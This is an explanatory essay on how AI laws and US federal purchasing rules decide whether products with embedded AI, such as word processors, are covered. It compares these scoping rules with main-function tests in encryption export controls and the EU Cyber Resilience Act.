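# How laws and purchasing rules decide whether a product with AI inside it is covered

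## How a rule decides whether a product with AI inside is covered

Governments have passed laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and written policies for buying it. Each law or policy needs a scoping rule, which defines the products, uses or firms it covers. Word processors are an awkward case for most of these rules. A current word processor checks spelling, offers to finish a sentence and, in many versions, drafts a letter from a one-line request. AI does part of this work, while fonts, page layout and printing don't need it. Few people would call a word processor an AI product, but a caseworker can use one to write the summary that somebody's benefits depend on.

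A rule that covered everything with AI in it would now take in a great deal of ordinary software. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects lists of AI uses from federal agencies, gives everyday examples in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), including planning a route in a map application, booking a place to stay and unlocking a phone by face. Hardly anyone wants the same paperwork for a phone's lock screen as for software that screens loan applicants. So the people who draft these rules add a trigger, a further fact that brings a product under the rule. The choice of trigger matters most for embedded AI, meaning AI that is one component or feature of a product that also does other things.

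### Counting as AI, and coming under the rule

Legal definitions of AI determine whether something counts as AI, but not whether a law covers a product that contains it.

Article 3(1) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may, but need not, adapt after deployment (European Commission, *Article 3*). It must also infer from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows.

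That definition excludes products mainly through the word "infers". A spam filter that learned from labelled emails meets it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind courts, exclude simpler things such as a database query, a spreadsheet without AI features, a chess program that searches for moves using hand-written rules, and a forecast that always predicts the past average.

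US federal law defines AI in more than one way. The definition in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter is close to the European one and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans set. Section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorisation act is looser. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) reprints its five alternative descriptions, which range from systems that learn from data to any "set of techniques" designed to approximate a cognitive task. OMB adopted the looser definition in its 2025 memo on how agencies use AI. It added that no system is "too simple to qualify", as the lawyers Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) reported in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*. A shop's sales forecast based on averages, which the European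 definition excludes, would therefore not fall outside OMB's definition merely for being simple.

US terminology changed again in September 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left the existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

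A feature that drafts text with a language model is AI under any of these definitions. In Europe, that alone has little legal effect. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The Act's main duties for permitted AI fall on a category called high-risk AI systems, and they don't begin to apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software can be high-risk only if it is an AI system. A spreadsheet program that gains a formula-writing assistant meets that condition but may well not be high-risk.

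Whether a product counts as AI and whether it is high-risk turn on different facts. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective, which matters to the definition of AI, might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately. Its intended purpose, which matters to high-risk status, is the job the provider means it to do, such as helping one department with certain tasks.

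### Model, system, product and use

A rule has to attach to something, and the word processor offers four candidates.

The first is the model, the trained part. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found many definitions of "AI system" but relatively few of "AI model", and many of those few were borrowed from the definition of a system. For present-day AI, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and the architecture that uses them.

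A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs, along with the configuration and other parts that connect them. By this definition, the system includes the standing instructions that a word-processor company sends to the model with each request, and any database in which the feature looks things up. A small add-on of extra trained parameters, such as one tuned for legal drafting, belongs to the model. Filters that screen the output could belong to either the model or the system, depending on whether they have trained parameters of their own. The European Commission considers that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

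The product is everything the customer buys, including features such as the print menu. The use is what a particular person does with it. Someone can use the same copy of a word processor to write both a birthday invitation and a recommendation to refuse a claim.

Existing rules apply to AI models, systems, products and uses. The AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. These duties apply however the model reaches the market. The Act's high-risk duties apply to systems. US federal purchasing policy exempts certain common commercial products that have AI inside, such as word processors. OMB's reporting instructions apply to uses, and require an agency to list a use of AI whether the AI is standalone or part of another application.

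What a rule applies to largely determines who must comply with it. Under the Act, a provider is the firm that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work. If a word-processor company licenses its model from an AI laboratory and sells the finished program to a housing authority, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the company is the provider of the system, and the authority is the deployer. A duty placed on the wrong party can be hard to carry out, because the laboratory cannot see the housing files and the authority cannot retrain the model.

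Courts and regulators have already faced this problem. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case over an app called AlienChat, in which the court blamed the app's developers, not the maker of the underlying model, for obscene output because components the developers had added led the model to produce it. They also describe Clearview AI, a US face-recognition company that built its system on up to three billion images. Clearview argued that its matching algorithm was a neutral component, technically separate from the database of faces. The company continued to operate in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that definitions decide outcomes, but it does show the sort of argument a company can make when the boundary is unclear.

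The line between system and product is, if anything, less clear. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that is no longer in force, defined an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that "operates in whole or in part using AI". Under that definition the entire word processor is one AI system, whereas a lawyer using Sun and colleagues' wording could reasonably count only the drafting feature. That choice largely determines the answer if the next question is what the system is mainly for, since the drafting feature is for AI drafting and the word processor is for writing documents.

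### Four triggers

Under a main-function test, a rule covers a product if the product's main purpose is to provide AI or another regulated technology. Such a rule would cover a program built to turn notes into finished reports, but not a word processor with a spelling aid. Much of the evidence comes from the seller, including the product's feature list, advertising and design, but how buyers use the product can also count. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB's federal purchasing memo, requires agencies to consider a product's purposes and functions, but its example of software that the policy probably covers is a word processor "primarily used for its AI functionality". The two kinds of evidence can conflict, since a company may still sell a product as a word processor when most customers use it only for AI drafting.

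Under an intended-purpose test, whether a product is covered depends on the use its provider intends. For example, a text-sorting program comes under a rule on hiring tools once its brochure offers to rank job applicants. Under the AI Act, the intended use is determined from the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The test's weakness is that the seller writes all of these. The European Commission's draft guidelines partly address this. A line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses would not help a provider whose examples or sales pitch promote them. If the materials present a system as good for almost anything and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. The provider still makes the first assessment, national authorities supervise,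 and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

A decision-role test makes coverage depend on how much weight a system's output carries in a decision about a person. Software that scores benefit claims is covered if officials grant or refuse claims mostly on the score, but not if the score is one of many things they consider. The evidence for coverage is therefore how the deployer uses the software. The European Commission points out that a recommendation, such as which candidate to hire, becomes a decision once an organisation applies it automatically. An employer can start doing this without telling the software company, which then has no way of knowing that its product is covered.

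Small differences in wording can change the result of such a test. OMB's purchasing memo describes "high-impact" AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision with significant effects. Lee and colleagues quote the phrase as "a principal basis" in the companion memo on AI use, issued the same day. If a decision rests on both an AI score and an interview, the score could easily be a principal basis without being the primary one. The difference may be a mistake, since the purchasing memo presents its wording as the companion memo's own definition, but an agency that wanted to keep a tool out of the category could cite the purchasing memo's version.

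A capability test depends on what the system can do, regardless of what the seller offers or what the buyer does. A rule on models able to find and exploit software flaws would cover such a model even if it were used only to finish sentences in a word processor. The AI Act has a test of this type for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The evidence is a test result, and whoever chooses the test, the model version and the safeguards left on controls that result. A model with dangerous abilities met the definition in Executive Order 14110 even if the provider shipped it with safeguards meant to block those abilities.

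### Missing the target

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers products that pose little risk, and under-inclusive if it misses products that pose a lot. Schuett found both faults in existing definitions of AI. Many cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. Some define AI as a system that achieves its goals, which leaves out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. Schuett concluded that lawmakers should stop using the term "AI" to set a law's scope and instead name the particular techniques, applications and capabilities that create risk.

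The AI Act keeps the term "AI" but does much of its sorting afterwards, by purpose and capability, which considerably weakens the complaint that the term is over-inclusive. A broad definition does little harm when narrower tests follow it. Schuett's objection still holds against a rule that relies on the definition alone. The complaint about vagueness holds even in Europe, because software that falls outside the definition of an AI system escapes the Act's rules for such systems altogether. A provider whose product is near the boundary therefore has a strong incentive to argue that it is just old-fashioned statistics.

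A seller can also keep a product outside a rule by relabelling, bundling or splitting it. Relabelling means changing how the seller describes the product but not what it does, as when a "candidate-ranking tool" becomes a "document organiser". Bundling means placing the AI inside a larger product that falls outside the rule as a whole, as when a program that writes reports from notes becomes a button in an office suite. Splitting means dividing one system into parts that each fall outside the rule when a regulator judges them alone, as when one module scores applicants, another sorts the scores, and a third drafts the rejection letters. Firms also do all of this for ordinary commercial reasons, and an office suite with a report-writing button looks the same whatever the motive.

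## US government purchasing and the exception for common commercial products

The Advancing American AI Act requires OMB to bring federal contracts for AI into line with government-wide guidance. It explicitly excludes word processors and some other everyday software from the products those contracts cover. President Biden signed the Act on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation law, according to AI Law Wiki's *Advancing American AI Act*.

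The Act defines an "AI system" as any software or tool that runs wholly or partly on machine learning or another form of AI. The software must also either exist primarily for researching, developing or implementing AI, or bring an AI capability into another system or business process. The second alternative covers embedded AI, but the Act excludes any "common commercial product" that has AI embedded in it. Congress gave two examples, word processors and map navigation systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB's memo on how agencies use AI (M-25-21), contains the full definition.

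Congress did not define "common" or "embedded". Taken literally, the exclusion might even cover a popular chatbot app, which is a common commercial product with a model inside it. The two examples suggest that the exclusion covers only products people buy mainly for reasons other than the AI, but the wording doesn't require that. H.R. 8516, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would copy the exclusion into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The September 2026 order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" did not change the legal definition.

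### Two factors and two word processors

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a Biden-era memo, introduced the test that Congress had not supplied. The Trump administration kept the test when it replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-22, the current purchasing memo.

Under M-25-22, an agency assesses whether the public can readily get the product for commercial use, which counts against anything specialised or customised for the agency. It also assesses whether the product has substantial non-AI purposes or functions, rather than having AI as "a primary purpose or functionality".

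OMB illustrates the second factor with two word processors. The memo likely covers a word processor that people use primarily for its AI functionality. The exception likely applies to one that is a common commercial product with substantial non-AI purposes and uses AI to suggest text or correct spelling and grammar. Because OMB says only "likely" in both cases, an agency can't treat either example as a guarantee.

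The 2024 memo included a third example of a word processor, one sold to the public in its ordinary form but customised for the agency buying it. OMB considered it likely covered because the customisation meant it was no longer a "common commercial product". M-25-22 omits this example. I doubt the omission matters much, since the first factor still mentions products customised for agency use, but a vendor that has adapted its office suite for one department now has slightly more room to argue that the suite isn't covered.

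Neither memo explains how to combine the two factors, but the examples suggest that a product is covered if it fails either one. The customised word processor failed only the availability factor, and the AI-heavy one fails only the purpose factor.

### Where the wording gives way

The second factor presents having "substantial non-AI purposes" and having AI as "a primary purpose" as alternatives, but many products fit both descriptions. For example, an office suite may offer page layout, tracked changes and mail merge, while its vendor advertises a drafting assistant as the reason to upgrade.

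An agency could resolve the overlap in the vendor's favour and treat substantial non-AI functions as enough to qualify for the exception. But an office suite would then stay outside the memo however much AI the vendor added, because it would still have non-AI functions such as page layout. OMB's example of an AI-heavy word processor also counts against this reading. OMB thinks the memo likely covers that product, even though it presumably has substantial non-AI functions too, since a word processor needs to handle ordinary writing and formatting.

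The better reading is that a product can be covered if AI is one of its primary purposes, but this is uncertain because the example's wording is stricter than the factor's. The factor's phrase, "a primary purpose", allows for several, while the example's, "primarily used for its AI functionality", seems to require that AI outweigh everything else. An office suite in which AI accounts for a third of the use might fit the factor's wording but not the example's.

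The example also depends on use, while the factor refers to purposes and functionality, which a buyer can find in a feature list. OMB doesn't specify whose use matters. If the relevant users are customers in general, the agency needs market data that only the vendor is likely to hold. If they are the agency's own staff, the agency has to predict their behaviour before it buys, and two agencies could reach opposite answers about identical licences. For example, staff in a press office might draft nearly everything with the assistant, while staff in a records office never open it.

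It is also unclear how to measure "primarily". Spelling and grammar suggestions run on almost every document, so by a simple count AI may already be the most-used function in an ordinary word processor. OMB can't have meant to cover that, because its example of an excepted product has those same functions. OMB seems to have had in mind how much the AI contributes to the finished document, but the memo contains no measure of that.

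Coverage also depends on what counts as the product, so bundling can change the result. A vendor might sell its assistant as a paid add-on with its own line in the price list. The memo would probably cover the add-on, because AI is its only purpose. If the vendor instead includes the same assistant in the suite at no extra charge, the agency would assess the suite as a whole and might well find that the exception applies.

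Neither factor depends on how the software will affect people, so the memo treats identical copies the same even if one helps write benefit denials.

### What coverage requires of an agency

When M-25-22 covers a purchase, agency officials with different kinds of expertise form a team, identify the uses they can reasonably foresee, and make an initial judgment about whether any would be high-impact. They test the products on offer as far as practicable before choosing one.

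The contract must then permanently bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on the agency's non-public inputs and the resulting outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents. It must also let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, and OMB advises keeping those data from the vendor. The contract also needs terms on privacy, ownership, and lock-in, meaning the cost and difficulty of switching to another vendor.

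For an office suite, the ban on training may matter most, because staff type unpublished government text into the assistant. If the suite falls within the exception, M-25-22 doesn't require the ban. In M-25-21, OMB recommends that agencies' contracts protect their data from being used to improve a vendor's commercial products. Other federal privacy and security rules still apply, but because this recommendation is only advice, an agency that accepts a vendor's standard terms could end up without an explicit ban.

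### When an update adds an assistant

Suppose an agency buys a plain word processor on a multi-year contract, and in the second year the vendor adds an assistant that drafts whole documents. M-25-22 has no rule that reclassifies a product mid-contract. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to options that an agency exercises after that date to renew or extend an older contract. The agency would therefore naturally reconsider the word processor at the next option or purchase, which may be a year or more after staff start using the assistant.

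OMB anticipated the problem in M-25-22, which tells agencies to consider requiring vendors to give notice before they add AI features to a product already under contract. But the provision cites a requirement in section 3(g) of the memo, which is actually about a shared repository of best practices. More seriously, the provision is one of the terms for AI contracts, so an agency that bought an excepted product had no obligation to consider it, even though the agencies that bought something with little AI in it most need the warning.

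M-25-21 has no such delay, because it applies to new and existing AI that an agency uses, whatever the date of the contract. If the update makes the assistant a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or benefits, the agency must assess and test that use before relying on it. For AI that the agency has already assessed, a "significant modification" calls for another review. OMB defines that as a change to the software or its context that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

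### AI that a contractor happens to use

M-25-22 separately excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally while performing a contract. OMB's example is AI that the contractor chooses to use when the agency hasn't directed it and the work doesn't require it. A drafting assistant that a consultancy uses to write a report for an agency would normally be excluded. If the contract calls for an AI tool that summarises public comments, the contractor's use of AI is not incidental.

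This exclusion depends on who decided to use AI and why, not on the product. It applies whether the consultancy uses a common word processor or a specialised model that would fail both factors if the agency bought it. The consequences for the public can be the same whoever made that decision. OMB acknowledges part of the difficulty. It warns of risks from vendors' unsolicited use of AI and tells agencies to decide when a solicitation should require vendors to disclose it.

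M-25-21 covers AI that is developed, used or acquired "by or on behalf of" an agency, and its own list of exclusions doesn't include incidental use by contractors. If a contractor chooses to use an AI score to screen benefit applications for an agency, the purchasing memo may not apply, but the agency would have trouble arguing that the AI wasn't used on its behalf.

### High-impact duties and inventories reach embedded AI

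The exception for common commercial products has much less effect under M-25-21 than under the purchasing memo. OMB applies M-25-21 to the functions of a system that use or rely on AI, rather than to the whole system. For a word processor with a drafting assistant, an agency therefore looks at what people do with the assistant's output and doesn't have to decide what the word processor is mainly for.

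A use of AI is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, or health and safety. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's file into an assistant, asks for a recommendation and largely follows it, that use could well qualify. The caseworker's signature wouldn't prevent this, because OMB allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight. If the caseworker had already made the decision and asked the assistant only to tidy the refusal letter, that use would ordinarily not qualify.

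OMB also presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision or action. One is translation, if the response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision. Office software routinely includes translation, so an agency could fall into this category without buying anything it thinks of as an AI product.

M-25-21 reprints the Act's definition of "AI system", including the exclusion for common commercial products, but the exclusion qualifies only that term. The memo's scope provision and its definition of high-impact AI both refer simply to "AI". For that term, OMB uses the looser definition from the 2019 defence authorisation act, which has no exception for commercial products.

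OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventories of AI uses support this reading. They let agencies report some widely used commercial tools collectively, including AI in word processors and map applications, the same two examples Congress used for its exclusion. OMB says that individual reports would be impracticable but that statutory obligations prevent agencies from leaving these uses out entirely. Agencies must still report individually any use they judge high-impact, a condition that would make little sense if AI in a word processor could never be high-impact.

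An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the staff who operate it. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact uses. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

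If an agency can't comply, it must stop using the AI functionality. When the AI is embedded in a larger product, such as an assistant in a word processor, the agency may only have to switch off the assistant and can keep the word processor, provided the vendor lets it do so.

An agency that makes high-impact use of an excepted product must test and monitor it under M-25-21, but M-25-22 does not require the agency to obtain contract terms that would oblige the vendor to help. M-25-21 partly addresses this gap. An agency that has no access to the code, model or data can query the service and examine the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Querying works with almost any assistant, but it is a poor substitute for access when the agency needs to find out why the assistant treats similar claimants differently.

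There is little public evidence of how agencies apply the purchasing exception, partly because OMB doesn't collect it. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* combines the agencies' lists of AI uses. OMB's instructions for those lists include fields for whether a use is high-impact and whether the system came from a vendor, but none for whether the agency treated the product as a common commercial one. Someone who found a word processor in the inventory might therefore still not know which purchasing rules the agency had followed.

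The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that much of the government uses, sorts its own AI uses into tiers in *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). The third tier combines AI embedded in existing platforms with applications that raise heightened privacy or civil rights concerns. An example is the face-matching in Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, which GSA treats as high-impact and subjects to extra testing, human review and continuous monitoring. GSA evidently doesn't treat AI more lightly because it is embedded, but this is indirect evidence, since it concerns GSA's use of AI and not how its buyers apply the exception.

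### Contract terms for the language model

Later federal terms focus on large language models. OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out a July 2025 presidential order against what the order calls "woke AI". It tells agencies to require by contract that the language models they procure be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order defines a large language model by its training data and its ability to answer prompts, whatever the surrounding product is for, so a model inside an office suite meets the definition just as one sold separately does. It is less clear whether an agency that buys the suite has "procured" the model, and the treatment of embedded AI depends on that.

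GSA has gone further in its own contract clause, but it changed the clause's scope between drafts. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes that this brought in the Act's exclusion for word processors and map navigation. In June, GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm, reported that this draft still left out AI embedded in common commercial products, and PubKGroup described a further exception for incidental language-model functions.

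The final clause reverses that treatment. Wiley (2026), in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, says it covers language models, chatbots, agents, "LLM-enabled" document or productivity tools, and similar systems. A product is covered only if the model's functionality is "a material feature" of it and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Wiley's account mentions no exception for common commercial products. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the final language included changes some industry groups had requested, but for sellers of office software the scope had widened since June.

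"Material" is probably an easier test to meet than "primary". A drafting assistant that the vendor advertises and staff use daily looks like a material feature of a word processor, even if most of the product has nothing to do with AI. A model that only corrects commas is less clearly material. An agency could therefore buy an office suite that M-25-22 excludes as a common commercial product but GSA's clause covers because of its assistant.

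The clause does not apply to a contract if the work doesn't require the language model, the government doesn't access it and it processes no government data. So if an agency disables the assistant for all its staff, the clause would probably not apply. The clause also does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems. However, Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that a contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, can identify internal tools to which the clause should apply.

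The clause could have considerable consequences for vendors of ordinary office software. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts with a click. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. According to Will, it must also report within seven calendar days any material change that makes the model's output materially more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. The clause also covers subcontractors that handle government data, so a laboratory that runs the model behind a vendor's word processor could have duties too.

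GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its purchasing regulation before formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation after public comment. Wiley noted that GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts open to other agencies. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts, for example when an update has introduced an AI assistant, but they are not required to.

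GSA dropped most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" from earlier drafts. The final clause instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. This change to GSA's contract language could not repeal M-26-04, OMB's instruction to agencies.

### Whether buying commercial enlarges the exception

OMB is meanwhile pressing agencies to buy commercial products instead of custom ones. Its memo M-26-12, *Guidance to Implement Executive Order 14271*, asked agencies to report by 4 May 2026 on recent and planned purchases of non-commercial products and services. For purchases above $10 million, agencies had to explain any decision not to move to a commercial alternative. They also had to describe how their senior procurement executives would review future non-commercial awards. The memo's appendix, which contains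 these instructions, doesn't mention AI.

M-26-12 probably increases the number of purchases that fall within the exception, though it doesn't change the exception's definition. An agency that would previously have bought a customised word processor, which M-25-22 likely covers, now has a reason to buy the standard version, which may fall within the exception. Some purchases would then lose the AI-specific contract terms as a side effect of a policy about cost.

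The effect has limits, because "commercial" is a wider category in federal purchasing law than "common commercial product" is in M-25-22. Purchasing law includes products of a type that businesses customarily use, even if the general public never sees them, and allows some modification for the government. Claims-handling software sold to insurers could easily be commercial under that law but would still have trouble with M-25-22's first factor, which counts against specialised products and those not readily available to the general public. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to would be available enough, but it would fail the factor concerning the product's purpose.

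### The principal-function test and California's test of intent

Federal purchasing rules dealt with products containing computers long before they dealt with products containing AI. The statutory definition of information technology, which M-25-21 adopts by reference, leaves out equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a federal contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying, has long also excluded equipment with embedded information technology if the equipment's "principal function" isn't handling data. Its examples include thermostats and medical equipment that can't work without computing. US export rules on encryption also use a main-function test.

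"The principal function" is a firmer test than "a primary purpose" because a product can have only one principal function. A thermostat may contain a processor and a network connection, but its principal function is to control temperature, and a buyer can establish that without studying how people use it. If the same test were applied to AI, it could exclude a word processor that M-25-22 likely covers, because the product's principal function is arguably still to produce documents even if AI writes most of the sentences. OMB's looser wording is harder to apply, but it can better account for AI taking over more of what a product does.

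California took a different approach in its March 2024 guidelines for buying generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The guidelines separated intentional purchases, in which a state body sets out to buy generative AI to meet an identified need, from incidental ones, in which generative AI comes as part of something else. For an intentional purchase, the state body had to do more work at the start, including assessing the need and the risks. Incidental purchases had fewer requirements, but the state body still had to monitor the AI and train its staff.

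The California distinction depends on what the buyer wanted, so a state office could acquire the same assistant intentionally in one purchase and incidentally in another. The buyer's intent is a weak guide to risk, because an assistant that nobody asked for can still summarise claimants' files. But a buyer usually knows what it set out to buy, while it may have no idea what share of a word processor's use is AI. Because incidental purchases kept some duties, putting a purchase in the wrong category mattered less than it does under M-25-22, where none of the memo's requirements apply to an excepted product.

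## Main-function tests for encryption and for connected products

Encryption and web browsers, like AI, turn up inside products people buy for something else. Cars, vending machines and exercise bikes can contain encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many governments control its export. Phones and news apps contain web browsers, which can give attackers a way in. Export rules and EU cybersecurity law handle these cases with main-function tests, which settle some details that OMB left open in its purchasing memo.

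### Why governments released some products with encryption

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments, including the US and nearly all EU members, that agree on lists of goods to control. The lists cover weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. Each government writes the lists into its own law. Category 5, Part 2 of the dual-use list covers information security, including encryption.

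A control on everything that contains encryption covers a lot of equipment with no particular security value, such as a factory robot with a secure maintenance link. In 2008 the US exempted items with "ancillary" cryptography from a 30-day technical review and twice-yearly reports. In December 2009 the Wassenaar members agreed to drop such items from the category. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US controls on dual-use exports, implemented this agreement in June 2010 with *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), the rule that added Note 4. According to BIS's *Identifying Encryption Items*, the aim was to focus the controls on encryption used for computing, communications, networking and information security.

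The wording appears in BIS's *Commerce Control List Supplement No. 1 to Part 774 Category 5* (2012). An item could qualify for release only if its "primary function or set of functions" was not information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information. Its encryption also had to be limited to supporting that primary function. The rule made exceptions for some items that send, receive or store information, including in support of entertainment and the management of medical records. Without these exceptions, a film player that receives encrypted video would have stayed under control because its primary function is receiving information.

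### From an exemption to a definition

BIS eliminated Note 4 as a separate note and moved its substance into entry 5A002.a of the US control list, which now describes what the control covers instead of what it leaves out. The new structure was in use by July 2017, when it appeared in BIS's *Flowchart 1* (2017). BIS maintains that the move did not affect the note's scope. Export Law Blog complained that the new version would be harder to explain to clients, especially software engineers, who tend to assume that a program is not covered if it calls the operating system's encryption instead of containing its own.

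An exporter now first checks what the encryption does. The entry applies only to "cryptography for data confidentiality", and BIS's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality* excludes functions such as authentication, digital signatures and copy protection. The entry would therefore not cover a key fob that uses cryptography only to prove to a car that it is the right fob. The encryption must also be stronger than a 56-bit symmetric key or the equivalent, which nearly all modern encryption is.

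According to BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5*, paragraph a.1 covers items with information security as a primary function, such as firewalls. Paragraph a.2 covers digital communications and networking, including routers and chat apps, and a.3 covers computers and other items that store or process information as a primary function. Paragraph a.4 covers components inside other products. The guidance's heading now extends to a.5, but its text explains only the first four paragraphs. An item that fits one of these paragraphs may still be exportable, but the exporter has to check for exclusions and then work out which authorisation the item needs.

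BIS defines "primary function" more fully than OMB defines "primary purpose". BIS describes it as the item's "obvious or main purpose", or the function that isn't there to support other functions. Its example is a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda. The machine falls outside the encryption control because its main purpose is to sell drinks and the message only supports that.

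The second half of that definition is more useful because it ranks a product's functions without measuring how often people use them. For a word processor, it would largely remove the need to measure how much of the use is AI. A drafting assistant is there to help produce documents, so it would be a supporting function even if every customer used it daily. OMB thinks its memo likely covers a word processor that people use primarily for its AI, but BIS's definition would probably exclude it.

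The definition leaves some doubt. The entry refers to "a primary function", which allows for several, while BIS's explanation seems to imply that each item has only one. "Information processing" is also a problem because it describes nearly all software. BIS addresses this by distinguishing general-purpose items from those built for one task. A general-purpose laptop is covered, but a child's laptop that connects only to a literacy site isn't, because its primary function is teaching children to read. A chat app is covered, but an app that a garage uses to discuss repairs with its customers isn't. The same distinction applies to chips. A general Wi-Fi chip for phones is covered, but one that lets a utility meter communicate only with its own readers might not be.

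These examples help an exporter more than the definition alone, but they leave many cases in between unclear. For instance, a garage's app might let customers message each other about anything, and BIS doesn't specify how much general chat would make it a communications product.

### A car with a telephone in it

Paragraph a.4 applies when a product's encryption both supports a non-primary function and is performed by a built-in component that Category 5, Part 2 would specify if it stood alone.

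BIS gives the example of a car with a built-in mobile phone, where only the phone's encryption is strong enough to matter. The car's primary function is transport, so paragraphs a.1 to a.3 don't apply. Secure phone calls don't help the car move, so the encryption supports a non-primary function and the first condition is met. The exporter must then assess the phone on its own. In this example the phone qualifies for Note 3, an exclusion for mass-market products, so 5A002 covers neither the phone alone nor the car. BIS reaches the same result for an exercise bike with a mass-market web browser.

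Suppose the manufacturer replaces the phone with a specialised encrypted radio that doesn't qualify for Note 3 and that 5A002 would cover as a standalone item. Then a.4 covers the whole car, even though the car is still for driving and the radio may be a tiny fraction of its price.

The result could change again if the same radio carried only maintenance data from the car's own controllers. BIS lists transport safety, maintenance and on-board controllers among its examples of items outside the entry. In that case, the encryption would probably support the car's primary function, as the vending machine's encryption does, so a.4 would not apply.

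Besides turning a negative into a positive, the rewriting made the component's own status part of the test, in paragraph a.4. On a literal reading of Note 4, a car would have lost its exemption for having even an ordinary built-in phone, because the phone's encryption wasn't limited to supporting transport. The new paragraph avoids that odd result. BIS may always have read Note 4 the same way as a.4, which would fit its statement that the scope did not change, but the current text is clearer.

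### Core functionality in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software whose expected use includes a data connection. Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Act covers a word processor that customers install but usually not one that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, because it applies to products and not to services that people only use remotely.

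Every covered product must meet the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. The main-function test determines how the manufacturer must prove compliance, a procedure called conformity assessment.

| Class | Examples | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | News apps, most smartphones | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, smart-home assistants, some connected toys | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards or an equivalent; otherwise an outside body |
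| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors (software that runs virtual computers) | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, payment terminals, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or a certification scheme if the European Commission makes one mandatory |

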